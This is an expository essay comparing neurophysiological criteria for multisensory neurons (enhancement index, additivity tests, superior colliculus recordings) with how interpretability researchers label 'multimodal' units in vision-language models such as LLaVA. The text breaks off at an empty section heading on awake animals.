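# Can the tests for multisensory neurons identify multimodal neurons in vision-language models?

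## What is measured in a brain cell, and what in a vision-language model?

A multisensory neuron is a brain cell that two or more senses influence. To find one, neurophysiologists might present an animal with a flash of light, then a burst of noise, then both together, and compare how strongly a cell responds each time. A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes both images and text. A user can, for example, show it a photograph and ask what is in it. The network contains hundreds of thousands of small computing elements, which its builders call neurons. Because the analogy to brain cells is loose, "unit" is the safer name.

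Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a network do, label some of these units "multimodal", often because a unit is active on both images and text. A physiologist might describe a brain cell in a similar way, but would be relying on a different measurement. To judge whether the physiologists' tests apply to a unit, we first need to know what each field records.

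### Spikes, trials and receptive fields

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical impulses that each last about a millisecond. A cell's spikes are all about the same size, so physiologists mostly just count them. Colonius and Diederich (2015), in *Measures of multisensory integration based on dependent probability summation*, give the traditional measure of a single cell's response as the number of spikes within a fixed interval after the stimulus. Some laboratories instead use the firing rate, which is that number divided by the length of the interval.

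Many cells also fire occasionally without a stimulus. This spontaneous firing is the cell's baseline, and experimenters usually subtract it. The number of spikes also varies when the same flash is repeated, so experimenters present each stimulus many times and average the counts across these repetitions, called trials.

A cell's response also depends on where the stimulus appears. The cell's receptive field is the region of space, or of skin, within which a stimulus changes its firing. If a cell doesn't respond to a light, it may be insensitive to light, or the light may have been outside its receptive field.

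Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020) used a fairly typical procedure in *Experience Creates the Multisensory Transform in the Superior Colliculus*. They lowered tungsten electrodes, with tips one to three thousandths of a millimetre wide, into the midbrains of anaesthetised cats, and counted an impulse as a spike only if it was at least three times higher than the background activity. The visual stimulus was a bar of light on a screen, and the auditory one was a tenth of a second of noise from one of 15 loudspeakers on a metal hoop. They placed both within the cell's receptive fields and kept them weak, because weak stimuli are more likely to reveal an enhanced response. Cells began responding to the noise about 18 milliseconds after it started but to the light only after about 60, so the team tried several offsets, from simultaneous onset to the light leading by 100 milliseconds. For each condition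 they averaged the spikes in the response window and subtracted the number expected from the firing rate in the half-second before the stimulus.

In the normally reared cats, the average response was 5.85 spikes per trial to the light and 4.30 to the noise. Claims about multisensory neurons are often about differences between counts this small, which vary a good deal from trial to trial, so the definitions in this field rely heavily on statistical significance.

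### Why the superior colliculus

Most of the classic recordings come from the superior colliculus, a paired structure on the roof of the midbrain. It turns the eyes and head, and in a cat the ears, toward a sudden event. Its upper layers respond almost only to vision. Its deeper layers also receive signals from hearing and touch, and some of their cells project to the motor structures that carry out the turn.

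The colliculus is convenient to study for three reasons. First, visual, auditory and touch signals reach it largely along separate fibres, so they often meet for the first time in a collicular cell. In many other parts of the brain, the signals may have mixed several steps upstream, and a recording there would show the result of the mixing but not where it happened. Second, the colliculus holds a map of space for each sense, and the maps line up. A cell that responds to lights ahead and to the left will usually respond to sounds from the same place, so an experimenter can put a lamp and a loudspeaker in the same spot and be fairly confident of stimulating the cell with both. Third, suitable cells are plentiful. Alvarado, Vaughan and colleagues (2007), in *Multisensory Versus Unisensory Integration*, report that the colliculus contains cells with every pattern of convergence among the three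 senses, and that visual-auditory cells are the most common.

Flashes, noise bursts and touches on the skin shaped the tests for multisensory neurons. These stimuli mean very little, and an experimenter can make them stronger or weaker at will, whereas a sentence has no equivalent of brightness to adjust.

### Convergence and integration

A cell that fires six spikes to a flash and four to a noise evidently receives input from both senses, which physiologists call convergence. If it fires six spikes again when the flash and the noise are presented together, the noise has added nothing to the response. If it fires twelve, it has integrated the inputs, meaning that its response to the combination differs from its response to either alone.

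The responses to the single stimuli are identical in the two cases and differ only when the stimuli are presented together. Physiologists took some time to be sure which case they were observing. Colonius and Diederich quote a later account of the 1980s, when physiologists still thought these neurons might be just a common route by which independent signals from several senses reached the same motor machinery. On that view, the stronger signal might determine the response each time.

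Experimenters can produce convergence without integration. Wang and colleagues compared six normally reared cats with five that had grown up in complete darkness, and so had never seen and heard an event together. They analysed only cases in which the cell responded reliably to the light alone, to the noise alone and to the pair, so every cell in the comparison had convergence. The response to the pair exceeded the stronger single response by an average of 95% in the normally reared cats (161 tests in 44 cells) and 6% in the dark-reared cats (45 tests in 25 cells).

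In the dark-reared cells, the two inputs still affected each other, but not cooperatively. After the first few tens of milliseconds, the response to the pair dropped about 8% below the better single response, and the team interpret this as competition between the senses.

Removing a cell's input from the cortex has a similar effect in animals that grew up normally. In cats, a region of the cortex called the anterior ectosylvian sulcus sends signals to the colliculus. Alvarado, Stanford and colleagues (2009), in *Multisensory Integration in the Superior Colliculus Requires Synergy among Corticocollicular Inputs*, report that without these signals, collicular cells still respond to each sense, but their response to a combination only matches their best response to a single sense. A test of only whether a cell responds to lights and to sounds would therefore give it the same label before and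 after the loss.

### Tokens, units and activations

A VLM receives its input as a sequence of tokens. Each token is a piece of text or a patch of an image, represented as a vector (a list of numbers). A program called a tokenizer splits text into words and fragments of words. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, show a description of a plate of doughnuts in which "doughnuts" takes up four tokens: "d", "ough", "n" and "uts". The model then looks up a learned vector for each token. In LLaVA 1.5 (7B), the open model from 2023 that Xu and colleagues used for most of their work, that vector has 4,096 entries.

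LLaVA 1.5 resizes an image to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the patches into vectors and passes information between them. Each patch token that reaches the language model therefore carries some information about the rest of the image as well as its own patch.

The language model itself is a transformer, a stack of layers with two main parts each. The first is attention, which brings information from other positions in the sequence into the vector at a given position, in proportions that the model computes afresh for each input. The second is the feed-forward network, which works on every position separately. The units that interpretability researchers study are usually the hidden values of this second part. In simplified form, a unit computes

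a = f(w · x)

where x is the vector at one position, w is the unit's own list of weights, and w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The activation function f then bends the result. LLaVA 1.5 uses f(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which stays near zero when z is strongly negative, approaches z itself when z is large, and dips slightly below zero in between. The output a is the unit's activation at that position. (In this model a second weighted sum then multiplies a before the result travels on. Xu and colleagues record the output of the activation function, which comes before that multiplication.)

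LLaVA 1.5 has 32 layers with 11,008 such units each, 352,256 in total. Each unit produces one activation per token. A picture takes up 576 tokens, so a picture with a hundred tokens of text gives 676 activations per unit and about 238 million for the whole model in a single pass. A physiologist recording from one cell gets only a handful of spikes per trial and has to repeat the trial.

Three differences between recordings from brain cells and activations from models matter more than the amount of data available. A model given the same input produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding, so there is no trial-to-trial scatter to average away. Tokens have positions in a sequence but not times, so nothing corresponds to a light that comes 60 milliseconds before a noise. Spontaneous firing also has no obvious counterpart, because a model with no input computes nothing.

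The biggest difference is in the wiring. A visual-auditory cell receives visual signals through some fibres and auditory signals through others, and both sets act on the cell at nearly the same moment. A unit has one input, the vector x, and applies the same weights to it whether the position holds an image patch or a word. The image occupies 576 positions and the text occupies others. The feed-forward computation doesn't combine information across positions, so an image can affect a unit's activation at a word only if attention has already carried information from the image positions into the vector at that word.

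### Three ways to join images and text

How much of that carrying goes on depends on the design of the model.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pairs of images and captions, so that the final vector for an image lies close to the final vector for its own caption and far from those of other captions. The model compares images and text only through these final vectors, so units in the image encoder receive no text tokens. They can respond to words only if the words are visible in the image, such as on a shop sign. A unit in the image encoder may be active both on photographs of dogs and on pictures of the written word "dog", but it cannot combine a photograph with a caption.

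LLaVA connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model through a small network, the projector, which converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model expects. These vectors, the image tokens, join the text tokens in a single sequence. Attention in the language model gives each position information only from itself and earlier positions. Since the image normally precedes the user's question, it can alter activations at the question's tokens, but the question cannot alter activations at the image tokens. A search for integration at the image tokens would therefore find none regardless of how the model handled the question, and the result would reflect only the order of the input.

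In a third group of models, image and text attend to each other throughout. ViLT, also from 2021, is a simple example. It feeds image patches and words into one transformer, where every position can attend to every other from the first layer. A unit's activation at any patch or word can therefore depend on both the image and the caption.

### Active on both

One of the LLaVA units that Xu and colleagues illustrate is highly active on image patches that show doughnuts and on the words for them. They call such units "multi-modal neurons". The unit shows something like the convergence seen in the brain cell, since both image content and text drive it. Removing the picture and measuring the unit's activation at the word "doughnuts" would test whether it also integrates the two. If the activation stayed the same, the unit would be detecting doughnuts in two formats without combining them. If it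 fell, that could be because the picture had been adding to it through attention.

The recordings cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because each of the 23,000 samples used contained both an image and a text. This is like a physiologist presenting a light and a noise together but never either one alone. The neurophysiological tests are designed to distinguish a cell that responds to either of two senses from a cell that combines them, and the same distinction has to be made for a unit that is active on both images and text. But the tests assume separate input channels, stimuli of adjustable strength, a resting firing rate and responses in spikes, and a unit in a VLM has none of these in any straightforward sense.

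## How do neurophysiologists classify a neuron as unisensory, bimodal or multisensory?

To classify a neuron, physiologists need to measure its response to a light alone, a sound alone, and the two together. Touch can replace either stimulus. Physiologists largely agree on how to take these measurements, but they agree less on which comparisons make a neuron "multisensory", and least on when to call its response "enhanced".

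### Collecting the three responses

Alvarado and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which they used on three adult cats. They searched with lights, sounds and touches until a cell responded, mapped its receptive fields, and then placed the test stimuli near the centre of each field.

The placement and timing of the stimuli both affect the result. In their tutorial review *Identifying and Quantifying Multisensory Integration*, Stevenson, Ghose and colleagues (2014) explain that a sound from outside a neuron's auditory receptive field will probably lower its response to a light inside its visual receptive field. They also report that the gain from a second stimulus is largest when the neuron's responses to the two stimuli would peak at the same moment, and that a long enough delay between the stimuli can turn the gain into a loss. A badly placed loudspeaker could therefore make sound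 look suppressive in a neuron whose response it normally increases.

Alvarado and colleagues tested each cell at five stimulus strengths, ranging from roughly the weakest that made it fire to the strength beyond which its response stopped growing. At each strength they presented the light, the sound and the pair eight times each, in shuffled order, with 8 to 20 seconds between trials. Shuffling guards against slow changes in the animal's state. If all the light trials came first and all the paired trials last, a cell that was becoming more excitable would seem to respond more strongly because of the sound.

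For each cell, they counted spikes in the same time window in every condition, and made the window long enough to cover the cell's longest response. The count depends heavily on the window. Stein, Burr and colleagues (2010), in *Semantic confusion regarding the development of multisensory integration*, illustrate this with a collicular cell whose response to a light and a sound together clearly exceeded the sum of its responses to each alone at first, but less clearly later. That cell could be described differently depending on whether the window was short or long.

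Neurophysiologists subtract spontaneous firing as the last step before any comparison. Alvarado and colleagues measured it for one second before the first stimulus, scaled it to the length of the window and subtracted it from each count. Without this subtraction, the sum of the light and sound counts would have included the spontaneous spikes twice, while the count for the pair would have included them only once.

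### From three responses to a label

V, A and AV are the average numbers of spikes per trial in response to the light, the sound and the pair, after subtraction. A cell's label depends on which single stimuli make it fire and on whether AV differs significantly from the larger of V and A (the maximum criterion). The table applies both tests to a cell that responds to light; for a cell that responds to sound, the first two columns are swapped.

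| Light alone | Sound alone | Both together | Type of cell | Multisensory, liberal definition | Multisensory, strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds | No response | Same as light alone | Unisensory | No | No |
| Responds | No response | Differs from light alone | Modulatory | Yes | Yes |
| Responds | Responds | Same as the larger single response | Bimodal, without integration | Yes | No |
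| Responds | Responds | Differs from the larger single response | Bimodal, with integration | Yes | Yes |

*Measuring multisensory integration* (Colonius and Diederich, 2017) gives both definitions. The liberal one, which Colonius and Diederich got from the physiologist Mark Wallace, covers any neuron that two or more senses drive or influence. The strict one requires the neuron's response to the paired stimuli to differ significantly from its response to the better single stimulus. The two definitions give different results for only one row of the table, the bimodal neuron whose response to the pair matches its best single response.

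That row can include many cells. In *A comparison of multisensory features of two auditory cortical areas*, a 2022 study, more than 60% of the neurons labelled multisensory showed no integrated response to combined stimuli. The row also includes cells from very young animals. Stein and colleagues reproduce recordings in which a cell from a 20-day-old kitten responded to two senses but fired no more to the pair of stimuli than to the better stimulus alone. By 30 days, some cells fired significantly more to the pair. The 20-day-old kitten's cell is therefore multisensory under the liberal definition but not under the strict one.

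Stein and colleagues, 16 authors from physiology and psychology, proposed using "multisensory" for any process or neuron associated with more than one sense, and "multisensory integration" only for a response to combined stimuli that differs significantly from the responses to the component stimuli. They also wanted "cross-modal" to describe only stimuli, so that a cross-modal stimulus could produce a multisensory response. These distinctions are sensible, but the 2017 definitions show that not everyone adopted them.

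The same authors considered "multimodal" perhaps the most problematic term still in common use. Clinicians use it for a disease with several treatments and statisticians for a distribution with several peaks. In touch research, "modality" can also mean a component of a single sense, such as light contact or joint position. Interpretability researchers have since given "multimodal" another meaning.

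### Cells that are easy to put in the wrong row

Only the third measurement separates a modulatory cell from a unisensory one. A physiologist who plays a sound, gets no spikes and stops testing will record a modulatory cell as purely visual. Stevenson and colleagues note that most single-cell studies have concentrated on neurons that respond to each sense alone, and that modulatory cells have received attention only more recently. Alvarado and colleagues tested their visual unisensory cells with single lights and pairs of lights, but not with light and sound together, so that group could have included some modulatory cells. A cell that fires only when the light and sound arrive together is even harder to find because experimenters usually search with one kind of stimulus at a time.

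Subtracting spontaneous firing can also change how a cell is classified. Colonius and Diederich analysed 84 blocks of recordings from 20 collicular cells, all with a significantly larger response to the two stimuli together than to either alone. In 57 blocks, one of the two senses produced no response by itself, which is the modulatory pattern. The other 27 blocks had spikes to both single stimuli, but in eight of them, subtracting spontaneous firing left no activity in one of the single-stimulus conditions. The cells in those eight blocks had looked bimodal only because they fired spontaneously.

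Stein and colleagues describe a more awkward case, in which a monkey felt a pattern, waited, and then saw one that either matched it or didn't. Neurons in V4, a visual area of the cortex, fired more to a picture when it matched than when it didn't. These cells look modulatory, because touch alone produced no spikes but changed their response to a visual stimulus. However, the touch was over before the picture appeared, and the cells' firing showed no sign of it during the delay. Stein and colleagues conclude that the cells probably weren't integrating two signals. The monkey had formed an expectation, which altered the visual response. The table applies only to stimuli whose effects reach the cell together. The same distinction will matter for a VLM, because it processes its input as a sequence.

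Stein and colleagues also distinguish integration from cross-modal matching, in which the brain compares stimuli from two senses to judge whether they are equivalent. If C1 and C2 are the responses to the two components and C1C2 is the response to the combination, matching tests whether C1 = C2, while integration occurs when C1C2 differs from the larger of C1 and C2. Matching requires the brain to keep the two signals separate enough to compare, whereas integration merges them so that neither can readily be recovered. They consider an association between features in two senses necessary but not sufficient for integration. For example, an animal may quickly learn that moving objects make sounds, but take much longer to learn to combine sight and sound into a better estimate of an object's speed. The doughnut unit in LLaVA shows such an association between features.

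### How large is the difference?

A label says only that AV differs from the larger single response. For the size of the difference, physiologists mostly use a formula that Alex Meredith and Barry Stein published in 1983:

enhancement index = 100 × (AV − max(A, V)) / max(A, V)

where max(A, V) is the larger of the two single responses. It goes by several names, including "interactive index" and "crossmodal response enhancement". If a cell fires 6 spikes to the light, 4 to the sound and 12 to both, the index is 100%. A negative value means that adding the second stimulus reduced the response, which physiologists call response depression.

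Because the index is a proportion, it gets very large when the responses to the single stimuli are tiny. If a neuron fires one spike to the light and four to the pair, the index is 300%, and if neither stimulus alone produces any spikes, the formula divides by zero. The index also leaves out the weaker response. With 6 spikes to the light and 12 to the pair, it is 100% whether the sound alone produces 5 spikes or none.

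The usual alternative takes in both single responses by comparing AV with their sum. This is the additive criterion. Stevenson and colleagues give its measure as the mean statistical contrast:

mean statistical contrast = Σ [AVᵢ − (Aᵢ + Vᵢ)] / n

Here i numbers the trials and n is the number of trials in each condition. The light on trial 3 and the sound on trial 3 were presented separately, so pairing them is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the average. The formula reduces to the mean response to AV minus the sum of the mean responses to A and V, measured in spikes. A positive contrast is superadditive, zero is additive and a negative one is subadditive.

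With raw spike counts, the same contrast is AV − A − V + B, where B is the number of spontaneous spikes expected in the time window used for all the counts. Statisticians call this an interaction contrast. We add B because AV includes the baseline once, but subtracting A and V removes it twice.

An enhanced response can fall on either side of the sum, or on it. For a cell that fires 6 spikes to the light and 4 to the sound, the larger single response is 6 and the sum is 10:

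| Spikes to both | Enhancement index | Contrast with the sum | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −17% | −5 | Depressed, subadditive |
| 6 | 0% | −4 | Unchanged, subadditive |
| 8 | +33% | −2 | Enhanced, subadditive |
| 10 | +67% | 0 | Enhanced, additive |
| 14 | +133% | +4 | Enhanced, superadditive |

An enhancement index above 100% always means the response is superadditive, because an exactly additive response has an index equal to the smaller single response divided by the larger, which can't be more than 100%. Below 100%, whether the response is superadditive depends on how strong the weaker single response was. In a modulatory cell the weaker response is zero, so the sum equals the larger single response and any enhancement is superadditive. A study with many modulatory cells will therefore tend to find more superadditivity, even if the cells aren't doing anything more elaborate.

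Stevenson and colleagues add that a depressed response is always subadditive, which holds as long as neither stimulus alone pushes the cell below its spontaneous rate. If the light alone adds 6 spikes and the sound alone removes 2, the sum is 4. A response of 5 to the pair is then depressed, because it is below the 6 for the light alone, but it is greater than the sum.

Physiologists also differ over what counts as depression. Alvarado and colleagues, like Stevenson and colleagues, compare the combined response with the larger single response, so the 5 spikes in the first row would count as depression if the drop from 6 were significant. Colonius and Diederich describe a stricter rule for inhibition, under which the combined response must fall below the smaller single response, so the cell would need to fire fewer than 4 spikes.

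### Testing for additivity

Alvarado and colleagues tested the maximum criterion with an ordinary t-test, comparing the eight trials that paired the light and sound with the eight trials of the more effective single stimulus. The additive criterion is harder to test because the light alone and the sound alone occur on different trials. No trial yields V + A, so the experimenter has to estimate how much the sum would have varied.

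Alvarado and colleagues used a resampling method that Stanford, Quessy and Stein had applied to collicular cells in 2005. They added the count from every light trial to the count from every sound trial, and the 8 by 8 combinations gave 64 possible sums. From these they drew eight at random, without putting any back, and averaged them. That average is one guess at what eight paired trials would have produced if the cell had simply added its inputs. They repeated the draw 10,000 times to build up a distribution of guesses, and then calculated

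z = (observed mean of AV − mean of the guesses) / standard deviation of the guesses

They called a response superadditive if its z-score was above 1.96 and subadditive if it was below −1.96. In between, they didn't reject additivity. One of their cells was superadditive with the two weakest sets of stimuli, with z-scores of 4.5 and 4.3, and additive with stronger ones, so a cell's classification on this test can change with stimulus strength.

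The threshold is more lenient than it looks. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. But the procedure centres its guesses on the observed averages of just eight light trials and eight sound trials, and treats that centre as exact. The observed mean of AV also has its own sampling error. If a cell simply added its inputs, and its paired trials varied as much as the sums, a rough calculation suggests that about one in five z-scores would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction. Scores above 4 are safe enough, but a score of 2.1 from eight trials is weak evidence that a cell does anything other than add.

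### A worked example

Colonius and Diederich report spike counts from one neuron in a cat's colliculus over 20 presentations of each stimulus. Including spontaneous firing, the neuron averaged 8.05 spikes per presentation for a light, 5.75 for a sound and 19.15 for both together.

The larger single response is 8.05, so the index under the maximum criterion is 100 × (19.15 − 8.05) / 8.05, or 138%. The individual trials overlap a little, because the pair produced only 11 spikes on each of its two weakest trials and the light alone produced 14 on its strongest. A t-test on the averages still gives a value of about 8.3, and roughly 2 is enough for significance. The cell responds to each sense, and its response to the pair differs from its best single response, so it belongs in the bottom row of the first table.

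The responses to the two stimuli alone add up to 13.8 spikes. The response to the pair exceeded that sum by 5.35 spikes, so it is superadditive, as is any response with an index above 100%. Twenty trials of each stimulus give 400 possible sums, and averages of 20 sums drawn from these have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the z-score is about 7.7. With the sampling error of all three average responses included, the excess is still nearly four standard errors.

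The number of trials also affects the label. With only eight trials per condition and the same variability, this cell's response to the pair would have had to exceed its response to the light by about 4.5 spikes, or 56%, to pass the t-test. A real enhancement of 30% would usually have been labelled "no integration".

Subtracting the spontaneous firing makes this cell's integration look stronger on one measure and weaker on another. The averages fall to 6.16, 5.24 and 16.08 spikes. The enhancement index rises to 161%, because the difference between the pair and the light shrinks only slightly, from 11.1 spikes to 9.9, while the response to the light, by which it is divided, shrinks proportionally more. The excess over the sum falls from 5.35 spikes to 4.68.

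The contrast fell because the laboratory counted spikes from the start of each response to its end, so the window differed between conditions. The subtraction removed 1.9 spikes from the light count, 0.5 from the sound count and 3.1 from the count for the pair. At the cell's spontaneous rate of 4.26 spikes per second, those amounts correspond to windows of roughly 440, 120 and 720 milliseconds. The pair produced more spikes partly because the response lasted longer. Within those windows, the firing rates are about 14 spikes per second for the light, 44 for the sound and 22 for the pair, so a physiologist who compared rates would report depression. With a common window, which Alvarado and colleagues used, comparing counts and comparing rates lead to the same conclusion.

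### What counts as "enhancement"

By the formula from 1983, a cell that fires 6 spikes to the light, 4 to the sound and 8 to both shows an enhancement of 33%. Not every physiologist would use the word. Populin and Yin, who recorded from cats trained to look toward lights and sounds, reserved "enhancement" in 2002 for responses above the sum. They followed King and Palmer, who had used the sum as the benchmark in guinea pigs in 1985:

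interaction index = 100 × (AV − (A + V)) / (A + V)

The same cell scores −20% on this formula. The neuron in the worked example scores 39% with spontaneous firing included, compared with 138% on the other index.

One argument for comparing the combined response with the sum of the separate responses is that the usual index uses only the larger of the two and ignores the weaker. Suppose a sound alone produces 4 spikes, but adding it to a light produces only 2 more spikes than the light alone. The sound then adds fewer spikes than it produces by itself, so "enhancement" seems a generous description. Stevenson and colleagues' table of measures lists this neglect of the weaker sense as the drawback of the index based on the larger response.

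Stein, Stanford and others objected in 2009, as Colonius and Diederich report, that a response between the larger single response and the sum might be mistaken for inhibition. The cell in the example fires more with the sound than without it, yet its score is −20%. A reader who saw only that score could easily conclude that the senses were suppressing each other. *The normal environment delays the development of multisensory integration*, a 2017 study of cats, gives another reason for keeping the older index: earlier work had found it the most sensitive measure of a collicular neuron's capacity to integrate.

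The objection applies to anybody who treats a negative score against the sum as inhibition, which Populin and Yin did not do. They kept "suppression" for responses below the larger single response and used "occluded" for responses between that and the sum. They would call the responses of 5, 8 and 14 spikes in the table above suppressed, occluded and enhanced, respectively. The two camps would agree on a cell's spike counts but disagree on whether to call its response of 8 spikes enhanced.

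The choice of word affects what a paper appears to have found. A laboratory that reports no enhancement under the additive criterion may have recorded many cells that another laboratory would call enhanced. The safest practice is to compare the combined response with both the larger single-sense response and the sum of the single-sense responses. *Multisensory integration enhances audiovisual responses in the Mauthner cell*, a 2024 study of a large neuron in the escape circuit of fish, reports an index for each comparison.

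A cell can pass the maximum criterion without combining its inputs. If it follows whichever input is stronger on each trial, its average response to the two stimuli together can exceed the larger of its average responses to each alone, but not the sum of those two averages.

### A five-group scheme for the cortex

The colliculus has no home sense, but much of the cortex does. Bieler, Sieben and colleagues (2017), in *Rate and Temporal Coding Convey Multisensory Information in Primary Sensory Cortices*, recorded from anaesthetised rats in two such areas: the primary visual cortex and the part of the touch cortex that serves the whiskers. They flashed a light, deflected the whiskers or did both, 100 times each, and counted a cell as responsive if its firing departed from its spontaneous rate by more than 1.96 standard deviations. They then sorted the cells into five groups:

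- **Unimodal:** the cell responds only to the area's own sense, such as touch in the touch cortex.
- **Cross-modal:** the cell responds only to the other sense, such as vision in the touch cortex.
- **Additive multisensory:** the cell responds to each sense and to the pair, and its response to the pair does not differ significantly from the sum.
- **Nonadditive multisensory:** the response to the pair differs significantly from the sum, in either direction.
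- **Nonresponsive:** no stimulus changes the cell's firing significantly.

"Cross-modal" here describes a type of cell, a usage that Stein and colleagues had hoped to end. A cell that responded only to light would be called unisensory anywhere in the colliculus. In the rats' touch cortex, such a cell is called cross-modal because it is unexpected there.

Bieler and colleagues also changed the formulas. With U for the response to the area's own sense, C for the response to the other sense and M for the response to both, they calculated

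enhancement = 100 × (M − U) / (M + U)

additivity = 100 × (M − (U + C)) / (M + U + C)

The enhancement formula compares the response to the paired stimuli with the response to the area's own sense, even if the other sense produced more spikes. Including M in the denominators keeps both measures between −100 and 100 when the responses aren't negative, so a nearly silent cell can't score several hundred per cent, but it also means the scores aren't comparable with the older ones. The cat neuron from the worked example, with its spontaneous firing included, would have an additivity of 16, compared with 39% on King and Palmer's index.

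To test additivity, they added each of 100 touch trials to each of 100 light trials, which gave 10,000 sums. They then drew samples of 100 sums, this time putting each sum back before drawing the next. As in the cat experiments, they built a distribution from 10,000 samples.

The five-group scheme and the maximum criterion can classify the same cell in opposite ways. Suppose a cell fires 6 spikes to a touch, 4 to a light and 6 to both together. By the maximum criterion it does not integrate, because adding the light did not increase its response to touch. But 6 is well below 10, the sum of the separate responses, and if the shortfall is significant, the five-group scheme puts the cell in the nonadditive multisensory group. If the cell instead fired 10 spikes to both, it would clearly have gained from the second stimulus, but the five-group scheme would class it as merely additive.

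## How often are the tests passed, in single neurons and in brain imaging?

In anaesthetised cats, most visual-auditory neurons in the superior colliculus pass the maximum criterion, which means they fire more to a light and a sound together than to the more effective of the two alone. Their response exceeds the sum of the two separate responses mainly when the stimuli are weak. In awake cats trained to look toward lights and sounds, few cells exceed the sum and many fall below their best single response. In brain imaging, researchers rarely find responses above the sum, even in regions they have good reason to consider multisensory.

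### Anaesthetised cats

Alvarado and colleagues tested 48 visual-auditory neurons and found significant enhancement in 42 of them, or 87%. This count is generous because they tested each cell at five stimulus strengths and counted it if any one result was significant. A cell whose response to the visual-auditory pair always equalled its best single response would have had up to a 12% chance of passing by luck. Across the individual tests, the pair produced more spikes than the better single stimulus in 78%, significantly more in 55%, and significantly fewer in 1.3%.

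The team also chose conditions that favored integration. In several neurons, the responses to the light and the sound began so far apart that the team delayed the sound by 50 milliseconds to get a strong interaction. This is a reasonable way to learn what a cell can do, but we learn less from it about how often the cell integrates the two signals when a cat is walking around.

Nearly all the responses to a light and a sound together were additive or superadditive when compared with the sum of the responses to each alone. Superadditivity was most common with the weakest stimuli and gave way to additivity as the stimuli became stronger. Subadditive responses were rare and occurred only with the most effective stimuli.

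*Evaluating the Operations Underlying Multisensory Integration in the Cat Superior Colliculus* (Stanford, Quessy and Stein, 2005), an earlier study from the same group, found much the same. The researchers tested each neuron across a range of intensities and found superadditivity mostly in a narrow range just above the threshold for a response. For most pairs of stimuli, the response was consistent with simple addition. Few neurons went all the way from superadditive to subadditive as the stimuli got stronger, so that progression describes the population better than it describes a typical neuron.

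The choice of cells can raise the pass rate further. *Predictability alters multisensory responses by modulating unisensory inputs* (Smyre, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reports significant enhancement in 94% of 50 collicular neurons from two anaesthetised cats. The team was studying how cells adapt to repeated stimuli, and they acknowledge a bias toward the neurons most suitable for that question. All 50 cells responded to the light alone and to the sound alone. The team also kept the stimuli weak. They averaged about 60 presentations of each, compared with Alvarado's eight, so they could detect smaller enhancements.

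Even in this favourable sample, the cells' average response to light and sound together was fairly close to the sum of their responses to each alone. They fired an average of 3.6 spikes to the light, 3.9 to the sound and 8.6 to both, which is about 15% above the sum. The 94% rate comes from cells that a laboratory picked because they responded well to both senses, so it does not estimate the share of all collicular neurons that integrate.

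### Two lights instead of a light and a sound

A cell might fire more to a light and a sound because two stimuli drive it harder than one. To check, Alvarado and colleagues ran a within-modal control on the same 48 neurons, using two bars of light inside the visual receptive field. Enhancement at any strength appeared in 17% of the cells, compared with 87% for the light and sound. Chance alone could account for up to 12%, so very little of that 17% may be real enhancement. Among 47 neighbouring cells that responded only to vision, 19% showed enhancement.

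Across both groups of cells, the second light significantly raised the response in 5% of tests, significantly lowered it in 19%, and made no significant difference in the rest.

When the team also added a second light to the light and sound, the average response went from 16.5 spikes to 17.1, which was not a significant change. So the gain from the sound doesn't seem to be a general effect of more stimulation.

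Alvarado, Rowland and colleagues (2008), in *A Neural Network Model of Multisensory Integration Also Accounts for Unisensory Integration*, analysed 158 cells from this series of experiments. Two lights together produced significant enhancement in nine cells and significant depression in 40. The response to the pair was close to the larger of the two single responses, while their sum overestimated it and their average underestimated it.

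This is good evidence that collicular cells treat a light and a sound differently from two lights, but it is less clear that the number of senses causes the difference. Two bars of light in different places look like two objects, and a cat can turn its eyes to only one at a time. A light and a sound from the same place are probably one event. Alvarado and colleagues offer roughly this explanation, and suggest that the colliculus treats separate visual stimuli as competitors by default. Their control changed the number of apparent objects along with the number of senses, and they didn't run the matching test with two sounds.

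### Inverse effectiveness

Proportional enhancement tends to be largest when the single stimuli are weak, a pattern physiologists call inverse effectiveness. Alvarado and colleagues observed it in 73% of their multisensory neurons. The average enhancement index was 280% at the lowest stimulus strength and under 40% at the highest. With two lights, the average index was under 40% even at the lowest strength and close to zero at higher strengths.

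The pattern makes intuitive sense, because an animal that can barely see or hear something has the most to gain from combining the two senses. But some of it arises because the enhancement index divides by the larger single response. For example, a cell might only add its responses to a sound and a light. The sound always produces 4 spikes, while the experimenter brightens the light so that its response rises from 4 spikes to 16. The response to the pair rises from 8 spikes to 20, but the enhancement index falls from 100% to 25%, even though the cell adds the two responses in both cases.

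Alvarado and colleagues found that the cell was superadditive with weak lights and additive with stronger ones. Plain addition could explain why its percentages fell, but not why it changed from superadditive to additive. Even that change calls for some caution, because spike counts usually vary more as they get larger. An excess of three spikes over the sum is therefore harder to detect when the sum is 30 than when it is 5.

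Holmes (2009), in *The Principle of Inverse Effectiveness in Multisensory Integration*, describes another way that chance variation alone can produce the pattern. It is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low or high measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose that a cell's true average is 6 spikes to a light and 9 to a light and a sound, and that the stimuli never change. Because spike counts vary, the average for the light may be 5 in one block of trials and 7 in another. If the response to the pair stays at 9, the index is 80% in the first block and 29% in the second. An analyst who sorts the blocks by their response to the light will find that "weak" responses go with large enhancement, although the light was equally effective throughout.

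The remedy is to fix the stimulus strengths in advance and compare results across them. Alvarado and colleagues did this, so the artefact is unlikely to explain their finding that enhancement fell as stimulus strength rose. They also plotted the probability of superadditivity against the sum of the measured single responses, and the artefact is more likely to have affected that analysis.

Holmes also warns about floor and ceiling effects. A cell that barely responds to either stimulus has almost no room to fire less, so an experimenter using very weak stimuli can observe enhancement but hardly any depression. Near a cell's maximum firing rate, the experimenter can observe depression but hardly any enhancement. Holmes advises avoiding both extremes and considering a measure such as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the variability of the responses. He also recommends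 shuffling the data many times to see how much inverse effectiveness appears by chance. He writes that after these corrections the effect may disappear from a dataset or even reverse.

### Awake animals

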